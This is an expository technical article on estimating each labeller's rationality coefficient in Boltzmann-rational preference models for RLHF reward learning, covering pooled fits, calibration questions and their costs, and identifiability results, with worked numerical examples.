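# Estimating how reliable each labeller is from preference data alone

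## Pairwise comparisons and the rationality coefficient

Reward learning is a family of machine-learning methods that infer what people value from their choices, so that nobody has to write the objective by hand. In the most common form, a person called the labeller compares two options, such as two summaries of the same article or two chatbot replies, and picks the better one. An algorithm then searches for numbers, one per option, that would explain the labeller's choices. An option's utility is the hidden number that measures how good it is, and the learned reward is the algorithm's estimate of that utility. Developers of large language models use this method in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), where they fit a reward to labellers' comparisons and then train the language model to produce text that scores well on it.

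Some labellers are more reliable than others. Some lack the background to judge, some hurry, and some click at random because they are paid by the task. The rationality coefficient, β, measures how closely a labeller's choices follow the utilities. Developers usually measure β with questions whose answers they already know, but such questions cost money and are often unavailable. The alternative is to estimate β from the same comparisons used to infer the utilities.

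### Why a choice counts only as evidence

Reward learning assumes that labellers choose with some randomness, and that they pick the better option more often the further apart the two options are in utility. It needs this assumption because any large set of comparisons contains many contradictions. If one labeller picks A over C and another picks C over A, no assignment of utilities makes both of them right, so a method that took every choice at face value would fail at the first contradiction.

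*Deep reinforcement learning from human preferences* (Christiano et al., 2017) introduced an early and influential version for deep learning. Labellers watched two short clips of an agent's behaviour and said which they preferred, that the two were equally good, or that they could not compare them. The algorithm fitted a reward function so that the difference between two clips' rewards predicted the labeller's choice. The paper compares these rewards to Elo ratings in chess, where the difference between two players' ratings gives the probability that one beats the other. The clips correspond to the players, and the labeller's choice corresponds to the result of the game.

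The usual formula for that probability is the Boltzmann-rational model. A labeller with coefficient β picks option i over option j with probability

P(i over j) = exp(βU(i)) / (exp(βU(i)) + exp(βU(j))) = 1 / (1 + exp(−β(U(i) − U(j))))

where U(i) and U(j) are the utilities. When β is 0 the labeller tosses a coin. As β grows the labeller approaches someone who never picks the worse option. Setting β to 1 for everybody gives the Bradley–Terry model, which dates from 1952 and which statisticians also use to rank sports teams and consumer products.

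The formula becomes easier to handle in terms of odds. Divide the probability of picking i by the probability of picking j, and take the natural logarithm. The result is the log-odds, ln(p/(1−p)), and under the Boltzmann-rational model it has a very simple form:

ln(p/(1−p)) = β(U(i) − U(j))

If a labeller picks the better option 95% of the time, the odds of picking it are about 20 to 1. The natural logarithm of 20 is about 3, so the rationality coefficient multiplied by the utility gap is about 3. The table below shows how often a labeller picks the better option for several values of the coefficient and the utility gap.

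| Utility gap | β = 0 | β = 0.5 | β = 1 | β = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 50% | 56% | 62% | 82% |
| 1 | 50% | 62% | 73% | 95% |
| 2 | 50% | 73% | 88% | 99.8% |

With a gap of 1, labellers with coefficients of 0.5, 1 and 3 pick the better option 62%, 73% and 95% of the time. The table lists 73% twice because a labeller with β = 1 facing a gap of 1 picks the better option exactly as often as a labeller with β = 0.5 facing a gap of 2. We could not tell these two labellers apart from their answers to those two questions, however many answers we collected.

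A very large coefficient can also make a labeller's answers less informative. In *Active Teacher Selection for Reward Learning*, Freedman, Svegliato and colleagues (2023) describe a system that learns about the relevance of research papers from three professors with coefficients of 0, 0.01 and 50. The third professor almost never errs, whether the gap in relevance is 1 or 5, so the answers reveal the order of the papers but almost nothing about the size of the gaps between them. A noisier professor errs more often on close pairs than on distant ones, so the error rate helps the system estimate the gap. They conclude that it is sometimes better to ask the noisier professor.

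### The likelihood of a set of comparisons

Fitting the model means finding the utilities, and where wanted the coefficients, that make the observed choices most probable. Number the comparisons, and for each one write w for the winning option, l for the losing one and s for the labeller. If the choices are independent of one another given the utilities and coefficients, the probability of the whole set is a product with one factor per comparison, as Shejole, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *Finding the Signal in the Spam*, write it:

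L = product over all comparisons of 1 / (1 + exp(−β_s(U(w) − U(l))))

This product is the likelihood. In practice people maximise its logarithm, which turns the product into a sum.

Suppose a labeller with β = 1 compares A with C three times and picks A twice and C once. If the utility gap is 1, the likelihood is 0.731 × 0.731 × 0.269, or about 0.144. The likelihood is highest, at about 0.148, when the gap is about 0.69, because the model then gives A a probability of 2/3, which matches the observed frequency. So when nothing else constrains a pair, the fit sets β times the gap equal to the log-odds of the observed frequency.

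Shejole and colleagues let β range from −1 to 1, where a negative value describes an adversarial worker who tends to pick the worse option, whereas Freedman and colleagues allow only values of zero or above. The upper limit of 1 is less restrictive than it looks, because multiplying all the utilities by a constant has the same effect on choices as multiplying all the coefficients by it.

Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, give one justification for the Boltzmann formula. Suppose a person's choices fall short of the best option by a certain amount on average. Among all the patterns of choice with that average shortfall, the Boltzmann pattern has the maximum entropy, meaning that it assumes the least about the person beyond the shortfall itself. Each shortfall corresponds to one β, and a smaller shortfall to a larger β. *Rationalizing Boltzmann Rationality*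 (2026) calls the model the default account of stochastic choice in reinforcement learning, but argues that earlier justifications had not derived it from normative first principles. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) points to random-utility models as an alternative, common in marketing research. In these models, a person adds a random disturbance to each option's utility and then picks the option with the highest total.

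Freedman and colleagues acknowledge that the formula misses many nuances of human decisions, but they keep it because it captures the important fact that people err more on close calls. But an inattentive labeller errs on easy questions too, which is evidently why Christiano and colleagues added a 10% chance that the labeller answers at random whatever the clips show.

### One coefficient for everybody

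Most systems never estimate β. Ghosal, Zurek and colleagues (2023), in *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards*, found that earlier work typically either left the coefficient out, which amounts to setting it to 1, or fixed it at a value chosen by rule of thumb. *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* (2026) still describes a fixed β as the standard approach. A fit that gives every labeller the same coefficient is called a pooled fit.

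In *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, for example, Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) collected 64,832 comparisons between summaries of Reddit posts and trained a reward model to minimise the average of −ln(1 / (1 + exp(−(r(w) − r(l))))), where r is the learned reward. This is the log-likelihood above with its sign reversed and no term for the labeller.

The labellers in the best-known RLHF datasets, which helped set the pattern for later work, disagreed quite often. Stiennon and colleagues (2020), who trained their labellers closely and monitored them throughout, reported that labellers agreed with researchers 77% of the time and that researchers agreed with one another 73% of the time. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, the InstructGPT paper, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) reported that their training labellers agreed with each other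 72.6% of the time, and that a second group, which had not taken the screening test, reached 77.3%. Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022) did not filter workers by agreement and gave every comparison equal weight. In *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, they found agreement of only about 63% between Anthropic researchers and their crowdworkers. Freedman and colleagues summarise the three papers as showing disagreement of 23% to 37% while assuming a single teacher.

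We can learn little about β from such agreement rates alone. If every pair had the same gap and every labeller the same coefficient, 73% agreement would mean that each labeller picked the better option about 84% of the time, which is a log-odds of 1.65. This log-odds is β times the gap, so β could be 1 with a gap of 1.65, or 3 with a gap of 0.55. Careless labellers on easy questions can therefore produce the same agreement rate as careful labellers on hard ones, and so can people who want different things.

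Setting the common β too high does more damage than setting it too low. Suppose A is better than C by 1 and a labeller picks C. A learner that assumes β = 3 gives this choice a probability of 5% under the true utilities, so this one mistake is strong evidence against those utilities. A learner that assumes β = 0.3 gives it 43%, so the mistake barely changes its estimates. Ghosal and colleagues prove more generally that when a person chooses badly, the likelihood of the true reward falls exponentially as the assumed β rises. In their simulated grid worlds, overestimating β hurt the learned reward much more than underestimating it did, and they advise erring on the low side. This advice applies to choosing a single shared β and doesn't protect against errors caused by differences between labellers.

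### How pooling can reverse an order

Suppose three options have true utilities A = 1, B = 2 and C = 0, and two labellers both judge by these utilities. The careful labeller (β = 3) compares only A with C, and the noisy one (β = 0.3) compares only B with C.

The careful labeller faces a gap of 1, so the log-odds are 3 × 1 = 3, and A wins 95% of the time. The noisy labeller faces a gap of 2, so the log-odds are 0.3 × 2 = 0.6, and B wins 65% of the time. Suppose a model is fitted to all the data with a single coefficient of 1 and C's utility fixed at 0, which is harmless because only differences matter. The estimated utilities then equal the log-odds, about 3 for A and 0.6 for B, so A appears to be the best option by a wide margin.

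Choosing a different common coefficient does not correct the ranking. With 2 in place of 1, the estimates become 1.5 and 0.3, in the same wrong order. More data does not correct it either. With a hundred comparisons from each labeller, the estimated lead of A over B is about 2.4, with a standard error of roughly 0.5. With ten thousand from each, the lead is still 2.4 and the standard error shrinks to 0.05, which makes the wrong ranking look more certain.

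The fit also looks excellent. It correctly predicts that A beats C 95% of the time and that B beats C 65% of the time. A common test of reward models is to check how often people chose the reply that the model scored higher. When Bai and colleagues did this, the rate for a model trained only on helpfulness data followed the curve 1/(1 + exp(−Δ)) very closely, where Δ is the difference in score. That is good evidence that the scores predict the choices of the crowd that supplied them, but the pooled fit of A, B and C would pass the same test.

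The example is contrived, since the two labellers never see the same pair, and sharing the work helps. If each labeller answers half of the questions on both pairs, A beats C in 76% of the pooled answers and B beats C in 82%. The estimates are then about 1.17 for A and 1.53 for B. The order is right again, but B comes out worth only 1.3 times as much as A, when it should be worth twice as much. If the two labellers also compare B with A, the problem becomes visible in the data. B beats A by a log-odds of 1.17, and A beats C by the same amount, so B should be 2.34 above C, but the direct comparison gives 1.53. No set of utilities with one common coefficient fits all three pairs. Freedman and colleagues cite a general proof by Shirali and colleagues that a single Boltzmann model cannot represent a mixture of several.

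Simulations by Xu, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *A Judge-Aware Ranking Framework for Evaluating Large Language Models without Ground Truth*, show the same thing at a larger scale. The labellers are AI judges that compare the outputs of language models, and each simulated judge was equally likely to receive every pair. The 95% confidence intervals from a pooled Bradley–Terry fit contained the true score less than 95% of the time. This coverage fell further as the number of comparisons rose, because the intervals narrowed around estimates that stayed biased. A model with a separate coefficient for each judge kept coverage close to 95%.

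Real projects lie somewhere between the rigged case and the even one. Bai and colleagues had each crowdworker choose between replies in a conversation that worker was conducting, so two workers did not normally judge the same pair. At one stage, roughly twenty people supplied about 80% of the data. If a careless worker favours one kind of topic and a careful worker favours another, a reversal can occur, but nobody can tell from the pooled data whether one has.

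If the coefficients are known, dividing each log-odds in the A, B, C example by the labeller's β gives the true utilities, 3/3 = 1 and 0.6/0.3 = 2. If the utilities are known instead, dividing the log-odds by them gives the coefficients, 3/1 = 3 and 0.6/2 = 0.3. Platforms approximate this second calculation when they test workers on calibration questions, which are comparisons whose answers they already know. Someone who has only the choices can do neither calculation, because each needs the result of the other.

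## Measuring labellers with questions whose answers are known

Developers usually avoid this circularity with calibration questions. The developer chooses comparisons with known utility gaps, collects the labeller's answers, and solves for the β that best explains them. The labeller then answers the real comparisons, and the developer uses the measured β to infer the unknown utilities.

### Solving for the coefficient

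If every calibration question has the same utility gap, the developer simply divides the log-odds of a correct answer by that gap:

β = ln(p/(1−p)) / gap

where p is the share of questions that the labeller gets right. Freedman and colleagues prove a version of this formula for repeated answers about a single pair of items.

Suppose a labeller answers 40 questions, each with a gap of 2, and gets 32 (80%) right. The odds of a right answer are 4 to 1, so the log-odds are 1.39, and dividing by the gap gives a β of about 0.69. The standard error of the log-odds is roughly 1/√(np(1−p)), where n is the number of questions and p is the share answered correctly. Here that is 1/√6.4, or 0.40, and dividing by the gap gives a standard error of 0.20 for β. The 95% interval for β runs from about 0.31 to 1.08. At the lower end, this labeller would pick the better of two options one unit apart 58% of the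 time, and at the upper end 75% of the time.

The interval narrows with the square root of the number of questions, so halving its width requires four times as many questions, or 160 per labeller.

| Questions | Correct | Estimated β | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 8 | 0.69 | −0.08 to 1.47 |
| 40 | 32 | 0.69 | 0.31 to 1.08 |
| 160 | 128 | 0.69 | 0.50 to 0.89 |

With ten questions the interval includes zero, so the developer can't rule out that the labeller is choosing at random. *Cheaper and Better* (2015), which compares ways of selecting good crowdworkers, also used ten control questions in a simulation with 31 workers and 1,000 items. All the selection methods improved with more control questions.

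Real sets of questions mix large gaps with small ones, and for these Ghosal and colleagues use maximum likelihood. They show a person a reward function r that they have chosen themselves, ask for choices that score well on it, and look for the β that makes those choices most probable. For several questions, the estimate is the β that maximises

the sum over questions of [ β·r(c) − ln Σ exp(β·r(c′)) ]

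where c is the option the person chose and the inner sum runs over all the options c′ on offer. In a comparison there are two options, and the bracket is simply the logarithm of the Boltzmann-rational probability. Setting the derivative to zero gives a condition that is easy to interpret: at the fitted β, the total reward of the options the person chose equals the total that the model expects from someone with that β.

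Suppose a labeller gets 14 of 20 questions right when the gap is 1, and 18 of 20 when the gap is 3. The one-line formula estimates β as 0.85 from the first group and 0.73 from the second. Maximum likelihood on all 40 answers gives 0.76, which is closer to the second estimate because the answers in that group constrain β more tightly.

A bigger gap does not always help. If a labeller answers every question correctly, the likelihood keeps rising as β grows, so the estimate is infinite. Under the model, a question is most informative about β when β times the gap is about 2.4, meaning the labeller answers correctly about 92% of the time. The best questions are therefore fairly easy for the labeller, and the developer needs a rough guess of β to choose them.

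### Why an answer key is not enough

For most questions with known answers, the key shows which option is better but not by how much. We can use it to measure a labeller's accuracy, but accuracy determines β no better than an agreement rate does, because it also depends on the gap in quality between the options. A labeller who scores 80% has a β of 1.39 if the gaps are 1, 0.69 if they are 2 and 0.35 if they are 4. We can still rank two labellers by their scores if they answered equally hard questions.

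Ghosal and colleagues obtain the gaps by assigning the reward. In their user study, the screen listed how many points each colour of tile earned, and participants judged paths across the tiles by those points. The researchers could then calculate the gap between two paths by adding up the points on each. It is much harder to see how to establish that one summary of a news article is exactly two units better than another.

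In an example about COVID-19 vaccines, Freedman and colleagues take the labellers' accuracy from outside data. The labellers are three diagnostic tests (a symptom survey, an antigen test and a PCR test), each treated as comparing an infected patient with a healthy one. Freedman and colleagues take each test's sensitivity, the share of infections it detects, from published studies and treat it as the probability of a correct answer. They then divide its log-odds by the utility gap and report coefficients of 0.36 for the survey, 1.32 for the antigen test and 2.54 for PCR. They did not have to set any questions, because other researchers had already checked the tests against known cases.

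They still needed a gap, and the coefficients depend heavily on its size. Their three coefficients correspond to sensitivities of 59%, 79% and 93% if the gap is 1. But the utilities in the same example run from 0.5 for a patient with a fever to 8 for a patient without symptoms, a gap of 7.5. With that gap, their coefficients would make the survey right 94% of the time and PCR almost never wrong. Presumably they rescaled the utilities for this step. With a gap of 7.5, the same sensitivities would give coefficients of 0.05, 0.18 and 0.34.

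### Does a measured coefficient improve the learned reward?

Ghosal and colleagues ran the most direct test of whether calibration is worth the effort. In their simulations, a person gives feedback about movement through a 10-by-10 grid of coloured tiles, and the reward consists of four numbers, one per colour. The person can give a demonstration by steering a path through the grid, a comparison by picking the better of two paths, or an emergency stop by deciding where to halt a robot along its path.

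For each form of feedback, the learner first fitted β from 20 answers, five under each of four known rewards. It then inferred an unknown reward from five more answers. Ghosal and colleagues compared this learner with one that assumed β = 1 and one that was given the true β. They scored all three by regret, which is 0 if the inferred reward leads to behaviour as good as the true reward would, and 1 if it leads to behaviour no better than random.

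When the simulated person was very noisy, the learner that used the fitted β had much lower regret than the one that assumed β = 1, and its regret was close to that of the learner given the true value. The average error in the fitted β was about 0.05 for demonstrations and emergency stops and 0.06 for comparisons. An error of that size is serious for a labeller with β = 0.1, though negligible for one with β = 1.

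Two further proofs help explain why setting β too high did more harm than setting it too low. If the person never errs, the true reward remains among the best-fitting rewards whatever β the learner uses, even one that is too low. As β rises, the learner concentrates its belief on fewer rewards, which makes it overconfident when the answers contain mistakes.

Setting β too low barely raised the regret, but it increased the error in the four reward numbers themselves. The value of β also matters when the learner decides what kind of feedback to request. In one simulation, the true coefficients were 0.1 for demonstrations, 10 for comparisons and 1 for emergency stops. A learner that assumed 1 for all three did badly, largely because it used the wrong coefficients to choose its questions.

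People also make systematic errors that no value of β describes. Ghosal and colleagues simulated people who ignored distant rewards (myopia), people who paid attention mainly to the most intense moments (extremal bias), and people who overestimated or underestimated the chance of good outcomes (optimism). For demonstrations, fitting β reduced regret under myopia and extremal bias but not under optimism. When people had both myopia and extremal bias, regret was 0.37 with β = 1, 0.11 with the fitted β and 0.05 with a perfect model of the biases. For myopic people, fitting β also helped with comparisons but made little difference for emergency stops.

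In their small study with real people, seven participants each gave five demonstrations and five comparisons under each of five rewards. For each reward, the researchers fitted β on the other four and tested how well the learner recovered that one. Fitting β improved the results significantly for demonstrations (p = 0.02) and for a learner that chose between the two kinds of feedback (p = 0.0001). The difference was not significant for comparisons alone (p = 0.34), because the participants answered them almost perfectly.

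The human evidence for calibration comes mostly from demonstrations, which the researchers deliberately made hard. The marker moved six steps a second and kept sliding if the participant did nothing. Comparing two paths with the scoring rule on the screen is far easier than comparing two chatbot replies, where labellers often disagree. A measured β may well matter more for chatbot replies, but this study did not test that.

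### What calibration costs

Someone, usually an expert, has to write the answer key. In *Who Annotates in NLP?*, Kunilovskaya, Bhatia and colleagues (2026) examined how papers on natural-language processing describe their labellers. To check their automated method, a team of twelve, from master's students to professors, built a reference set of 72 annotation tasks. They estimate the staff cost at about €6,300, or nearly €90 per task. A single comparison should cost less, because each of these tasks had 26 categories to fill in. On the other hand, their key contains no utility gaps.

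Questions with known answers also take up labellers' time without revealing anything about the unknown reward. In simulations by Ghosal and colleagues, 20 of every 25 answers went to calibration. *Adaptively Learning the Crowd Kernel* (2011) describes tasks of 50 comparisons in which 20% were "gold standard" questions, chosen because earlier users had overwhelmingly agreed on them. *The Challenge of Variable Effort Crowdsourcing* (2021) cites a rule of thumb that would require fewer control questions, setting their number at the square root of the number of labels a worker provides.

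That rule gives too few calibration questions when each labeller does little work. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025) presents Community Alignment, a dataset of preferences from 3,603 labellers in five countries. The median labeller made 67 comparisons. The square root of 67 is about 8, and 8 calibration questions would leave β even less certain than in the first row of the table above. Forty questions would add 60% to the median labeller's work, and 160 would more than triple it.

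The cost grows with the number of labellers. Ghosal and colleagues paid each of their seven participants $15 for about 45 minutes, or $105 in all. Labellers for Community Alignment earned between $28 and $90 an hour, so paying each of them for a session of the same length would cost roughly $76,000 to $243,000, not including the cost of writing the questions.

Labellers may also recognise the test items. *The Challenge of Variable Effort Crowdsourcing* notes that questions from a small pool come up repeatedly and that workers flag them. Workers have good reason to look for them when pay depends on the result. In *Subjective Image Quality Assessment with Boosted Triplet Comparisons* (2021), each assignment contained one hidden test question, and a worker who got it wrong lost the pay for the whole assignment. A worker who spots the tests and takes more care over them will appear more consistent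 than they are on the real questions. The developer then overestimates β, which is more harmful than underestimating it.

Test items can be too easy even if nobody recognises them. *Play Favorites* (2025), a study of bias in AI judges, gave its human labellers attention checks made from replies to unrelated prompts, sentences with their word order reversed, and text with up to a third of its characters missing. The study removed labellers who repeatedly failed, and average accuracy on the checks in the final dataset was over 97%. Such checks catch people who do not read, but they give very little information about β. If the gap between a sensible reply and a scrambled one is 10, a labeller with β = 0.35 passes 97% of the checks but picks the better of two options one unit apart only 59% of the time.

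A coefficient measured at the start can also go out of date, because labellers get tired or learn the task. *MultiWorldBench* (2026), which evaluates AI-generated video, therefore tested labellers on 30 samples before the work began and checked their work throughout. The team inspected a random 20% of each batch and gave the whole batch to a different labeller if the error rate exceeded 10%. These inspections catch a decline in quality, but they require someone to judge a fifth of the data again.

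The most serious doubt is whether a β measured on test items applies to real ones. Ghosal and colleagues found that the β that best described an optimistic demonstrator varied from one reward to another, so a value measured on calibration rewards was a poor estimate for other rewards, though β hardly varied for myopic demonstrators. β may also vary with expertise, since a labeller may be consistent about computer code and erratic about medical advice. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) describes work by Daniels-Koch and Freedman (2022) in which β depends on the question as well as the labeller. If so, calibration measures a labeller's β only for questions like those in the test.

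### When nobody has the answers

For some tasks, no answer key can be made. *On the state of reporting in crowdsourcing experiments* (2021) calls test items fairly common where the task allows them. But one researcher who took part in that study said that open-ended tasks have no "golden data", which makes quality control "almost near to impossible to achieve".

*Users as Annotators* (2025) lists known-answer tasks among the standard ways to estimate reliability, but notes that preference data often have no true labels. The instructions for Community Alignment, for example, told labellers to rely only on their own opinions and not to consider what the company or others might value. Labellers who follow those instructions can't be wrong, even when they disagree with each other.

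Developers can still look for preference questions whose answers are known. *A Technical Survey on Statistical Modelling and Design Methods* (2018) describes partially subjective questions, which have several right answers and at least one wrong one. The attention tests for Community Alignment relied on clearly wrong answers. A prompt might ask for a school science essay, and only one of the replies would be an essay, while the others dealt with a Mediterranean cruise, a recipe and a joke. For the *THAI Speech Emotion Recognition (THAI-SER) corpus* (2025), every set of tasks included two recordings that studio directors had chosen because the emotion in them was unmistakable. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) recommends "clear case" items, such as replies that are obviously wrong or off-topic, as a baseline for labellers' consistency, and offers rules of thumb for projects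 that can't build them. All of these items are easy, so they are least useful for telling a fairly good labeller from a very good one.

Recent preference datasets have mostly used such tests, or other signs of carelessness, to decide whom to keep. Community Alignment used attention tests for 9.4% of the tasks in its training phase and removed anyone who failed two or more. It also asked labellers to justify some choices in writing, and over the whole project it removed more than 350 people for failing several checks. *XPASS-Vis* (2026), a dataset of aesthetic ratings, had no answer key. It excluded 16 of 145 labellers for rating repeated items inconsistently, giving nearly the same rating to everything, or answering too fast.

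*Omni-Reward* (2025) screened comparisons instead of labellers, and dropped 15% of its samples because the labellers could not reach a consensus. This makes the data cleaner but removes evidence about noise. Under the Boltzmann-rational model, two labellers with β = 1 disagree 47% of the time when the reward gap is 0.5, even though neither is careless. If developers discard such pairs and fit β to the rest, the labellers will look more consistent than they are.

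Kunilovskaya and colleagues found that 72% of crowdsourced studies on subjective and social topics filtered or validated finished labels, as did 62.5% of the others. Such screening is used to decide whether to keep or discard a person or an answer. It doesn't give a reliability coefficient for each remaining labeller, so the pooled fit treats them all alike.

The other hard case is a task that experts can't judge reliably either, because their answer key contains errors too. In the study by Kunilovskaya and colleagues, even when the task was to extract facts from published papers, two people working independently gave the same answer only 79.2% of the time before discussing their differences. *Play Favorites* used three expert passes to set a range of acceptable ratings and counted any rating within it as accurate.

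Errors in the key distort the estimate. Suppose a labeller is right 95% of the time and the key is wrong on a random 10% of questions. The labeller then agrees with the key 86% of the time, so the log-odds fall from 2.94 to 1.82 and the estimate of β is almost 40% too low. If the key is no better than chance, every labeller appears to have a β of zero. Mistakes that labellers share with the experts are worse, because a labeller with the same misconceptions scores higher than one who is right.

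Assigning labellers a criterion avoids some of these problems. People who disagree about what makes a good reply can still all judge which of two replies is more concise, and the developer can give points for concision as Ghosal and colleagues gave points for colours. *Omni-Reward* takes a step towards this by attaching a written criterion to each comparison. But the resulting β describes how well people apply somebody else's standard, which may differ from how consistently they apply their own. Ghosal and colleagues acknowledge that their method assumes they can "incept" a reward into a person's head, and they leave fitting β without an assigned reward to future work.

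### The case for a few known answers

Despite these drawbacks, calibration can measure β on an absolute scale, which the real comparisons alone can't do. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* makes the stronger claim that estimating β requires a calibration reward, because the choices alone do not determine it.

The absolute scale matters when a developer compares labellers from two projects that share no people or questions, or when a whole pool of labellers gets worse at once. If everyone becomes half as consistent, the real comparisons look exactly as they would if the options had become closer in quality, but scores on the calibration questions fall.

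A developer can get this scale without calibrating every labeller. Suppose calibration gives one labeller a β of 0.69, and in the real comparisons she picks A over C 80% of the time. Dividing the log-odds of 1.39 by 0.69 gives a utility gap of 2 between A and C. A second labeller, who has never seen a calibration question, picks A over C 60% of the time, a log-odds of 0.41. If he judges by the same utilities, his β is about 0.2. A joint fit estimates the utilities and everyone's β from the same comparisons, and a few calibrated labellers can set its scale.

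An error in the anchor also distorts the estimates of the gap and the second labeller's β. If the first labeller's true β were 0.35, the gap would be 4 and the second labeller's β would be 0.1. But the first labeller would still be about 3.4 times as consistent as the second, because the error changes both coefficients by the same factor.

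## What comparisons alone can and cannot determine

Without the calibration in that example, the comparisons still show that one labeller is about 3.4 times as consistent as the other, but they don't show how large either coefficient is. Even the ratio depends on which pairs both labellers judged, and on assumptions that have to come from outside the comparisons.

### One labeller

Maya, the more consistent labeller, picks A over C 80% of the time, so her β times the utility gap is 1.386. Doubling her β and halving every utility would leave all her choice probabilities unchanged, so asking her about more pairs doesn't help to separate β from the scale of the utilities.

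Her comparisons do determine the ratios between the gaps in utility. If she picks B over C 60% of the time, the log-odds are 0.405, so A is 3.4 times as far above C as B is, whatever her β. The zero point and unit of the utilities are still open, much like the choice between Celsius and Fahrenheit for temperature. If one rise in temperature is 3.4 times as large as another in Celsius, it is also 3.4 times as large in Fahrenheit.

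### Two labellers who share utilities

Her colleague Tom picks A over C 60% of the time. Suppose that he and Maya judge by the same utilities and differ only in noise, which is the assumption of shared utilities. The same gap then lies behind both log-odds, and it cancels when we divide one by the other:

β(Maya) / β(Tom) = 1.386 / 0.405 = 3.4

The ratio is 3.4 whether the gap is 0.1 or 100. *Relatively Rational* (2024) fits utilities and coefficients together, and relies on the ratio not changing with the gap to recover the ratios between labellers without calibration data.

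Freedman and colleagues turn the same idea into an estimator for a single pair. If P is the probability that a labeller picks the worse option, then

estimated β = ln(1/P − 1)

This is the calibration formula without the division by the utility gap, and it gives 1.386 for Maya (P = 0.2) and 0.405 for Tom (P = 0.4). The proof rescales the utilities to 0 for the worse option and 1 for the better one, then solves the Boltzmann-rational formula for β. The estimate is therefore measured in units of that pair's gap. If the gap is unknown, estimates are comparable only when all the labellers have answered questions about the same pair, because each pair has its own unit.

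The researchers tested the estimator on two simulated labellers with coefficients of 0.01 and 1.0. They ran a random policy for 1,000 steps and rescaled the estimates so that the larger one equalled 1. Over 100 runs the mean squared error was 0.061, which they take as a sign that the procedure is accurate.

The rescaling removes much of the possible error. The larger true coefficient is exactly 1, so the rescaling makes the error for that labeller zero whenever the estimates come out in the right order. If the 0.061 is an average over both labellers, always guessing 1 for the consistent labeller and 0.36 for the noisy one would give the same error, although the noisy labeller's true coefficient is 0.01. The result does show that the estimator usually gets the order right. A run with the order reversed would have an error of at least 0.49, so at most about one run in eight can have been reversed.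 The result is much weaker evidence that the estimator can measure a ratio of 100 to 1.

Estimating a ratio also takes a lot of data when one labeller is noisy. With 100 answers each from Maya and Tom, the 95% interval for Tom's log-odds runs from almost 0 to 0.81, so the ratio could be below 2 or above 100. With 1,000 answers each, the ratio lies between about 2.5 and 4.8.

### The general result

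Xu and colleagues prove the corresponding theorem for any number of labellers and options. Suppose that the options do not all have the same utility, and that two different sets of numbers, U with β and U′ with β′, give the same choice probability for every pair and every labeller. Then there are constants a (not zero) and b such that

U′(i) = a·U(i) + b for every option, and β′ = β/a for every labeller.

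Conversely, any change of this kind leaves all the choice probabilities unchanged. The comparisons therefore determine the utilities up to a shift and a scale, and the coefficients up to a common factor.

The proof takes only a few lines. The curve 1/(1 + exp(−x)) always rises, so equal probabilities must come from equal values of x. For every labeller k and every pair of options,

β_k(U(i) − U(j)) = β′_k(U′(i) − U′(j))

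Now let j be a fixed reference option, C, and divide both sides by β′_k:

U′(i) − U′(C) = (β_k/β′_k)(U(i) − U(C))

The left-hand side does not depend on the labeller, so the right-hand side can't either. At least one option differs from C in utility, so β_k/β′_k must be the same for every labeller. This ratio is a, and b is the remaining shift.

A project with 5,000 labellers therefore has only one undetermined scale, the same as a project with two. To choose one solution, Xu and colleagues require the utilities to sum to 0 and the logarithms of the coefficients to sum to 0, so the coefficients multiply to 1. The table shows what this convention and some alternatives imply for Maya and Tom.

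| How the scale is set | Maya's β | Tom's β | Gap between A and C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficients multiply to 1 | 1.85 | 0.54 | 0.75 |
| Larger coefficient equals 1 | 1 | 0.29 | 1.39 |
| Gap between A and C equals 1 | 1.39 | 0.41 | 1 |
| Calibration gives Maya 0.69 | 0.69 | 0.20 | 2 |

Every row predicts that Maya picks A 80% of the time and Tom 60%. Only the last row contains information from outside the comparisons.

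When the coefficients have to multiply to 1, each labeller's coefficient depends on who else is in the pool. In one experiment by Xu and colleagues with eight AI judges, the coefficients range from 0.046 to 3.51. Without the weakest judge, the other seven coefficients would have to multiply to 1, and the highest would fall to about 2.3 even if the ratios among the seven stayed the same.

The constant a can also be negative, because reversing the sign of every utility and every coefficient leaves all the products unchanged. The data therefore fit two kinds of crowd equally well: people who see that A is better than C and pick A, and contrarians who see that C is better and pick A anyway. Xu and colleagues rule out the contrarian reading by allowing only positive coefficients, which the logarithms require anyway.

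This convention is harmless if nobody is adversarial. Suppose another labeller, Ravi, picks A over C only 30% of the time, a log-odds of −0.85. If all three share utilities, Ravi's and Maya's coefficients have opposite signs, and which of the two is the contrarian can't be determined from the comparisons. To tell, a developer has to trust one of them, assume that most labellers try to answer well, or know the right answer to at least one question. A fit that allows only positive coefficients can at best give Ravi a coefficient near zero, which wastes the information in his reversed answers.

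### What the labellers must have in common

The theorem requires unequal utilities because labellers facing equally good options would all choose at random, whatever their coefficients. Near-ties are almost as uninformative. On a pair where Maya picks the better option 52% of the time, Tom should pick it 50.6% of the time. Distinguishing that reliably from a coin toss would take about 28,000 of his answers.

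The theorem also assumes that every labeller can receive every pair, which is rarely true in real projects. Before fitting their own real data, Xu and colleagues check the weaker condition that the comparisons link all the options, directly or through other options. *A Statistical Framework for Ranking LLM-Based Chatbots* (Ameli, Zhuang and colleagues, 2024) assumes the same weaker condition for a model without labeller coefficients. Such links are enough for a pooled fit but not for estimating separate labeller coefficients.

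The earlier example of a reversed ranking shows why. The careful labeller compared only A with C, with log-odds of 3, and the noisy one compared only B with C, with log-odds of 0.6. Both A and B are linked to C, so the data pass the check. Giving the careful labeller a β of 3 sets the scale and puts A at 1 above C. If the noisy labeller's β is 0.3, B is 2 above C and is the best option. If that β is 0.6, A and B are tied. If it is 3, B is only 0.2 above C. All three solutions fit the data perfectly, so the data determine neither the ratio of the coefficients nor the order of A and B.

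Counting the unknowns leads to the same conclusion. Once the scale and the zero point are fixed, N options and K labellers leave (N − 1) + (K − 1) numbers to estimate. With three options and two labellers, there are three numbers to estimate but only two log-odds in the data.

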